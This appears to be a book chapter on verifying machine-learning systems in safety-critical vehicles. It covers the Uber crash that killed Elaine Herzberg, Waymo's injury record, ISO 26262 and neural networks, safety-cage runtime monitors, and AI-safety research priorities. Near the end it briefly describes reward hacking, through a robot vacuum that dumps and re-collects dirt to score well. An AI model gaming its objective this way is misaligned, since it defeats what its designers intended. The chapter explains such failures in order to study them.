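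Uber's system predicted an object's path from its previous positions and a typical goal for that type of object. If a person is 4 feet closer to the car's lane than they were a second ago, a program can work out when they will reach it. But whenever the system changed an object's classification, it discarded the earlier positions, and speed can't be calculated from a single position. The system then had to rely on the typical goal alone. It assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would probably follow the lane, and that an unknown object, which had no goal, would stay where it was. Neither assumption allowed for Herzberg walking across the lanes.

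The system classified the pedestrian as a stationary object 1.5 seconds before impact and planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved too far for that plan to work.

The software also made no provision for people crossing away from a crosswalk. It could recognise a pedestrian there, but did not assign crossing as the pedestrian's goal. It might still have predicted the crossing from a pedestrian's movement if it had kept the same classification throughout, but it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

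### One second without braking

Uber had limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three-quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. If avoiding a collision required harder braking, or braking that built up too abruptly, the system waited one second. During that second it checked whether the danger was real and looked for another path, and the operator could take over. Uber wanted to keep the car from braking violently for hazards that did not exist. But the system did not warn the operator when the second began.

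If maximum permitted braking could still prevent the crash after the wait, the system applied it. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently. It was not designed to brake hard just to make an unavoidable crash less severe.

The wait lasted from 1.2 seconds to 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Removing the wait alone would not have helped much. Stopping from 43 mph at 7 metres per second squared, the most braking Uber's system allowed, takes about 87 feet, and only about 73 remained. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. By a rough calculation, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. After the crash, Uber removed the wait and raised the build-up limit to 20 metres per second cubed. Together, these changes would have reduced the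 impact speed to about 24 mph. A correct prediction a few seconds earlier would have made far more difference.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off during autonomous driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes were not designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British test centre, also tested a real car with a moving dummy and bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

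### The operator as monitor

Uber had turned off Volvo's automatic braking and restricted its own, so it depended on the operator. The NTSB found that she was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again one second before it. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

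The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators as contributing factors. People are bad at watching for rare failures, and they get worse as the automation becomes more reliable. Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators about five months before the crash. It had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

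### A system that mostly followed its design

The driving system reported no faults during the trip. It discarded the earlier positions, delayed the braking and then slowed gently, as Uber had designed it to. A test against that design would have passed all three behaviours. The failures were therefore mainly failures of validation, because the design did not suit a street where people cross between junctions. Uber knew that people crossed this way, since its operators routinely met such pedestrians and their training included dummies that stepped into the road.

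It is harder to tell whether the wrong classifications were failures of verification or validation. Missing her would have been a failure of verification if Uber had written a requirement for recognising a person with a bicycle at night, but without one the system violated no requirement. The operator broke the rules most clearly, since Uber banned phones and told operators to watch the road. Uber neglected to check that operators followed these rules, which was a failure of verification. Relying on one person to watch the road for hours was a mistake in the safety plan itself.

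Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If each trip was a full 11.2-mile lap, they had covered about 560,000 miles there. A car with ten times the death rate of human drivers would have a 94% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. The record was even less informative because operators were there to intervene.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. The simulation confirms that Uber had fixed the known problem, but it is weak evidence of how the software would perform in other situations. When road tests resumed in December 2018, Uber used two operators, kept Volvo's braking system on, and limited the cars to 25 mph on a one-mile loop in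 Pittsburgh.

### What 271 million driverless miles show about injuries

The largest published record now comes from Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project. By the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The crash rates per million miles were:

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
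|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The comparison group is all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same areas, including drunk and distracted ones. Waymo took the human drivers' crashes from police records, left out freeways, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It counts injuries to anyone in a crash, inside or outside its car, regardless of who was at fault. Waymo did the analysis itself, but the analysis uses crash reports that federal rules require, and other researchers can download the data.

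The difference in injuries is too large for chance or the main adjustment to explain. Waymo raised the human injury rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported to police. Without that adjustment, Waymo's rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. Serious crashes are few, about 3 for Waymo where human drivers would have had about 58, but even the upper end of Waymo's 95% range, about 9, is far below the human figure.

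A comparison with sober drivers in new cars would be more demanding, but Waymo cannot make it directly because nobody records how many miles such people drive. A study of insurance claims over 25 million miles makes part of this comparison. Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of cars from 2018 to 2021, so old cars in the comparison group account for little of the difference.

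In September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and estimated that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The evidence of fewer injuries is strong for the streets it covers, though the exact number depends on the correction for unreported crashes.

The results may not carry over to other roads or versions of the car. Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for each, and relies on a separate safety case to approve new releases. In July 2026 it was preparing to go driverless in four more cities and had begun testing its system in a new Hyundai model with a specialist on board. The data also exclude freeways, where Waymo had driven too little for a comparison. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles ordered the company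 off the state's freeways in November. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

### Why the record cannot yet settle the question of deaths

Waymo does not publish a separate death rate because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant comparison. Its total is slightly below the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a car with no deaths.

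Fatal crashes are part of the serious category, so that category should contain at most about three of them. If there were none, the 95% upper limit on the fatal crash rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national death rate in 2013. If there were three, the estimate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, with a 95% range from about 0.2 to 3.2. On fatal crashes, the record is therefore compatible with the cars being much safer than human drivers or no safer. The national figure is only a rough benchmark, since it includes freeways and counts people killed, whereas Waymo's method counts vehicles involved in crashes.

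With so few events, a single unusual crash can change the result. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes an August 2026 crash in Dallas in which a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. The crash falls outside the published data, but Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so a similar one in any of the five areas would count against its cars.

Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in them. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are a good reason to expect fewer deaths of the kinds that human drivers cause. But the simulations began with human crashes, so they could not reveal a fatal mistake that only an automated car would make, such as repeatedly losing track of which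 way a pedestrian was walking.

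## Carmakers face neural networks: ISO 26262 and the 2018 review of the literature

The automotive counterpart to DO-178B is ISO 26262, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published in 2011. It covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, and its software rules assume that engineers specify what a component must do before they program it. By 2017 carmakers were using neural networks to recognise lanes and pedestrians, and researchers had begun to ask how much of the standard would still work for such software.

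### Rating a hazard and choosing the methods

Engineers who follow ISO 26262 begin by listing hazards, such as the car braking hard for no reason. They rate each hazard by how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, how badly it could injure people, and how easily a driver could keep control. Together these ratings determine the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest. Hazards rated below A need only ordinary quality management.

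Each hazard leads to a safety goal, which engineers break down into requirements for the system and then for its hardware and software. These requirements inherit the ASIL. Part 6 of the standard lists software development methods and grades how strongly it recommends each one at each ASIL. At ASIL C, for example, it highly recommends graceful degradation, in which a failing system keeps its most important functions running. At ASIL D it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

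This scheme does not suit self-driving cars very well. A hazard gets a lower rating if the driver can easily control it, but a driverless car has no driver to do so. The standard also defines a hazard as a source of harm from a malfunction. Uber's driving system reported no faults on the night it killed Elaine Herzberg, so an analysis of malfunctions alone could have missed the behaviour that led to her death.

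### Which methods suit a learned component

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, counted 75 software methods in Part 6. Of these, 41 concern the architecture, or how components fit together, and 34 concern individual components. The researchers assumed that programmers would still write the architecture and that machine learning would replace only individual components. They then sorted the 34 component methods into three groups:

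| Can engineers use it on a learned component? | Example |
|---|---|
| Yes, as it stands | Fault injection, by breaking links in a network or changing weights at random |
| Yes, after adapting it | A walk-through, in which reviewers go through a program step by step |
| No | Never using one variable name for two purposes |

About 40% of the methods, roughly 14, fell into the last group. Many others needed no change, but the highly recommended ones among them mostly applied at the lower ASILs, where safety matters less.

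Like Jacklin's tally for DO-178B, this count gives every item equal weight, although losing some of the methods would matter little. Naming conventions, for example, make code easier to review, but a network has no variable names. Salay and colleagues therefore suggested that the standard specify the purpose of each method, such as making a program clearer, and let developers choose how to achieve it. That would remove the bias towards conventional programming languages, but developers would still have to find a way to make a network clear.

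A follow-up report, Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, gives a more informative measure. It considers two obstacles separately. Nobody can fully specify what a pedestrian looks like, and nobody can interpret a network's weights. For each ASIL, the report calculates

score = (total weight of the methods that still work) / (total weight of all the methods)

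A highly recommended method has a weight of 2 and a recommended one a weight of 1. If a list contains two highly recommended methods and one recommended one, and only one of the highly recommended methods still works, the score is 2/5, or 40%. The averages over the four ASILs were:

| Component | Verification methods that still work | Testing methods that still work |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but engineers can interpret it | 50% | 52% |
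| Full specification, but engineers cannot interpret it | 26% | 97% |

"Verification" here means methods such as inspection and formal analysis, with testing counted separately. A network that recognises pedestrians has both problems. The report gives no score for that case, but the score cannot exceed the lower figure in each column, so at most about a quarter of the verification methods and half of the testing methods would remain.

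Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace the missing specification. A requirement such as "brake for any pedestrian in the lane" applies to an unlimited number of scenes, but a training set contains only some of them and may include few of the dangerous ones. Training also does not count as verification, because the algorithm fits the network to those same examples.

The 2017 paper proposed that engineers specify whatever they can. For example, if no pedestrian is more than 9 feet tall, a simple check can reject any "pedestrian" taller than that. The paper also suggested running several networks trained on different data and treating disagreement as a warning. Like DeepXplore, this method misses errors that all the networks share.

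Salay and colleagues also wanted the standard to discourage end-to-end networks, which compute a steering command directly from the camera image. ISO 26262 relies on dividing a system into parts that engineers can check separately. An end-to-end network may develop something like separate parts during training, but retraining it on slightly different data can rearrange them completely. DeepXplore and DeepTest had tested steering networks of this kind.

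### Finding papers through their citations

Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018), in *Safely Entering the Deep*, reviewed earlier research on verifying and validating safety-critical systems that use machine learning. They worked with Volvo's car and truck companies and two Swedish engineering firms. Because different fields used different terms for the subject, the group followed citations instead of relying on keyword searches:

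1. They chose 14 papers by hand to represent different authors, publishers and topics.
2. They looked through each paper's references and through later papers that cited it.
3. They kept a paper if it dealt with engineering a machine-learning system, involved an autonomous physical system such as a car or aircraft, and addressed verification, validation or safety analysis. Two researchers collected candidates and two others checked them.
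4. They repeated the search from the papers they had added.

After four rounds, the review had 64 papers, including the original 14. Its published list repeats four works and uses one number for two different papers, so the true total may be nearer 61.

Of the 64 papers, 29 appeared between 2002 and 2007, mainly about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, and 25 appeared between 2013 and 2016, mainly about cars. Nineteen of the 64 concerned no particular industry. Borg and colleagues concluded that carmakers could learn from aerospace engineers' work a decade earlier.

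The recommendation is sensible, but the two peaks are weak evidence of how much research each industry did. Borg and colleagues had included a 2003 survey of NASA's neural-network research among their 14 starting papers specifically to find work from that period. Following citations also tends to find papers by people who cite each other, and the third and fourth rounds returned many papers by the same few NASA researchers. The group acknowledges both risks and calls the choice of starting papers a major threat to the validity of any such review.

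Some of the aviation research would not apply to cars. Much of the flight-control work dealt with networks that learned in flight from a few sensor readings, whereas carmakers mostly wanted fixed networks that process camera images. A proof that learning stays stable does not show that a fixed network will detect a pedestrian.

The review also ranked the challenges that the papers described, with state-space explosion first at six mentions and robustness second at four. Borg and colleagues use "state-space explosion" for any difficulty caused by an enormous range of inputs, which is broader than its meaning in model checking. The ranking rests on little evidence, since all 21 challenges came from eight papers. The papers offered solutions more often than they described challenges. Most of the solutions were formal methods, control theory or probabilistic methods, and none addressed how to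 write requirements for a learned component or how to combine one with conventional software.

### Six workshops and the safety cage

Borg and colleagues also held six workshops with their industrial partners. Participants kept returning to robustness, which the engineers' own standards define as working correctly despite invalid inputs or difficult conditions, but they often used the word to mean little more than "something you can trust". The group illustrated it with a camera that detects animals on the road. If the network misses an animal, the car may hit it, and if it detects one that is not there, the car may brake suddenly and be hit from behind. Uber had delayed its cars' braking to avoid the second kind of error.

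The participants wondered whether they could treat a wrong classification like a hardware failure, for which ISO 26262 sets target rates. A network that is right 99.9% of the time and classifies ten images a second makes about 36 errors an hour. Engineers assume that such hardware failures are random, but a fixed network will probably repeat a mistake on similar images, so several wrong classifications in a row are much more likely than they would be if its errors were random. The participants also could not say how accurate a network had to be, or what complete test coverage of one would mean.

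The idea they liked best was a safety cage, a runtime monitor similar in purpose to those on NASA's F-15. The cage checks whether each input resembles the network's training data. If an input is too unfamiliar, it switches to a "safe track", a simpler system without machine learning that might, for example, stop the car. Engineers can develop the safe track by conventional methods.

Borg and colleagues drew on a 2011 paper by Heckemann and others, which argued that a safety cage could also simplify approval. The complicated driving function would need only ordinary quality management, while the much simpler cage would meet the high ASIL. This works only if the cage detects every dangerous situation that the driving function might cause. If the cage itself needs a neural network to recognise unfamiliar images, its developers still have to show that a neural network meets the high ASIL.

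Deciding what counts as unfamiliar is also difficult. A safety cage must react both to images near the boundary between two answers, such as "animal" and "no animal", and to images unlike the training data. Varshney and colleagues, whose work the review describes, showed that distance from the boundary is not a reliable guide where there were few training examples. An image there may lie far from any boundary only because the network had too little data to learn where the boundary should be. Even a cage that checks for both kinds of image may miss an adversarial example.

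### What 49 practitioners thought

To check their findings, Borg and colleagues ran an online questionnaire in July and August 2017. Forty-nine people working on safety-critical systems answered, 20 of them in the car industry and 14 in aerospace. The rest worked in fields such as railways and the process industry.

Twenty-nine respondents said that using machine learning in safety-critical products would be important to their organisation, and 29 said that their organisation considered machine learning particularly difficult to verify and validate. Only ten thought their organisation was well prepared. Robustness ranked highest among the seven challenges, with 29 people calling it extremely important. The respondents considered all seven important, and rated adversarial attacks only slightly lower than the others.

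Simulated test cases ranked highest among the five types of solution. Eighteen people called them extremely promising and another 12 moderately promising. Probabilistic methods came last, although they were among the most common solutions in the published papers.

These results are a useful record of what some engineers thought, but a poor guide to the industry as a whole. Borg and colleagues recruited people through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups, so anyone interested enough could answer. Thirty-eight of the 49 respondents worked mainly in Europe. Even a random sample of 49 would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points on the 59% who called robustness extremely important. Between seven and 13 people gave no opinion on each challenge or solution.

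None of the respondents considered themselves an expert in machine learning, and eight knew nothing about it. This probably affected the ranking, because those who knew more tended to consider transparency and state-space explosion more important. A group of specialists might have put one of these first. Robustness may also have ranked high partly because the word can mean so many things.

The questionnaire had no rating question about the safety cage. Support for it came from the workshops and from one automotive architect, who wrote that any autonomous driving would have to stay within "guard rails". Borg and colleagues chose the safety cage, together with simulation, as their next project, but the survey support for simulation is much stronger.

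### Five research communities and their citations

*Applications of Neural Networks in High Assurance Systems*, edited by Schumann and Liu (2010), shows the field before deep learning became popular. One of its 11 chapters describes the F-15 project's design and flight tests, and another, by Nguyen and Jacklin, discusses why flight controllers that learn are hard to verify. Others cover a submarine, a fuel cell, crude-oil blending and faults in car engines. Most chapters are about control, and no chapter title mentions image recognition.

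Eight years later, *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018) described a field with many more logicians and software testers. It lists 17 tools for checking neural networks, of which seven verify properties, as Reluplex does, seven deal with resistance to adversarial changes, and three generate tests. One of the testing tools, DeepCover, adapts MC/DC from aviation software. The survey also summarises more than 30 papers on neural-network control, many of which use Lyapunov functions to prove stability and demonstrate the result only in simulation.

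Machine-learning researchers contributed the work on adversarial examples and on safe reinforcement learning. Xiang and colleagues describe one method in which a person watches a system learn by trial and error and blocks any catastrophic action. Once the person has judged enough actions, the researchers train a second program to take over the blocking.

These communities cited each other, but unevenly. At least eight of the roughly 61 works in Borg's review appear among the about 160 references in Xiang's survey, including Reluplex, two papers by Pulina and Tacchella, and Gupta and Schumann's confidence tool for the F-15. But Xiang and colleagues cite neither Jacklin's papers nor the book by Schumann and Liu. They cite a 2002 paper by Hull, Ward and Zakrzewski on verifying neural networks in safety-critical applications, but their summary describes a 2017 paper on adversarial examples, presumably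 by mistake.

The difference arises partly because Xiang and colleagues concentrated on recent formal methods. Researchers working on car safety cited more widely. The 31 references in the 2017 paper by Salay and colleagues include a chapter from Schumann and Liu's book, Kurd and Kelly's work on safety cases, Reluplex, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Amodei and others. Three reviews are too few to measure how isolated the communities were, and their reference lists cannot show whether researchers used the work they cited.

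Borg and colleagues included the paper by Amodei and others among the 14 papers they started from, so its presence in their review does not show that engineers were citing it. They also tried to sort the engineering challenges into that paper's five categories, which include unwanted side effects and reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The categories did not cover the challenges in the reviewed papers, so the group had to create its own.

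### Verification and validity in AI safety

The engineers' vocabulary reached a wider audience in 2015 through a document on AI research priorities, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*. It first appeared in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and accompanied an open letter that more than 8,000 people signed. It divides the problem of making AI systems behave as intended into four parts:

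- **Verification:** how to prove that a system has certain formal properties.
- **Validity:** how to ensure that a system that meets its formal requirements does not behave in unwanted ways.
- **Security:** how to prevent deliberate manipulation by unauthorised people.
- **Control:** how to keep meaningful human control once the system is running.

The first two correspond to the engineers' questions about building the system right and building the right system, though "verification" here puts more emphasis on proof. Russell and colleagues write the typical result of a proof as "if the environment satisfies φ, then the behaviour satisfies ψ". Such a proof can fail to protect anyone if the assumption φ is false, as when the sensor on the Liverpool group's aircraft misses another aircraft, or if the requirement ψ is wrong. For a wrong requirement, Russell and colleagues give the example of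 a robot vacuum cleaner that must clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do this by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

No proof can rule out a mistake of this kind, because nobody has a separate formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against. Security and control deal with problems that remain even if the requirement is right at the start. The operator in Uber's car, for example, was a means of control.

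The document cites three earlier works on verifying neural networks and calls adaptive control theory highly relevant. But Russell and colleagues thought much remained to be done before anyone could be confident that a learning system would meet its design criteria in realistic conditions. They also considered future systems that repeatedly modify themselves. Gordon had worked out which changes to a simple plan need no new check, but the systems Russell and colleagues had in mind would have to reason about the reliability of their own successors. Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a sufficiently powerful formal system from doing this in the obvious way for another system much like itself.

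### The standards that followed

Borg and colleagues expected carmakers to need new standards rather than small amendments to ISO 26262. One such standard, ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", was already in preparation. It covers harm that occurs without a malfunction, including harm from the limitations of sensors and algorithms and from foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting the automation too much. ISO published it as a preliminary specification in 2019 and as a full standard in 2022. Salay and Czarnecki had pointed out that the draft dealt with these limitations through hazard analysis and vehicle tests but did not specify how to develop the software itself, so the gaps they had found in Part 6 of ISO 26262 remained.

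UL 4600, which the US safety organisation UL first published in 2020, requires the developer of a self-driving vehicle to present a safety case, as Rushby had recommended for adaptive flight controllers. The standard lists topics that the safety case must address but does not require a particular design or set of tests.

The most direct response to the problem of learned components is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a 172-page specification. It covers "output insufficiencies", systematic errors and random hardware errors in a vehicle's AI. The first would include a network's failure to recognise a pedestrian even though it runs exactly as programmed. The specification describes properties that developers can use in a safety argument. It concentrates on machine learning in general and does not detail particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

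In February 2026 ISO marked the specification for revision, though it also lists a planned two-part successor as abandoned. Work on two supporting reports began in June 2026, according to the German standards body DIN. DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* covers practical examples, and its *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* covers how to measure safety, a question the workshop participants had been unable to settle.

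ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 26262. UL's *What to expect with version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) reports that the new edition will adapt Part 6 to machine learning. UL did not expect the edition before 2027. In October 2026, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 8*, which covers supporting processes, reached the stage at which national standards bodies vote on a draft. Part 6 appears to be further behind, since DIN's *Road vehicles* page lists it as a working draft.
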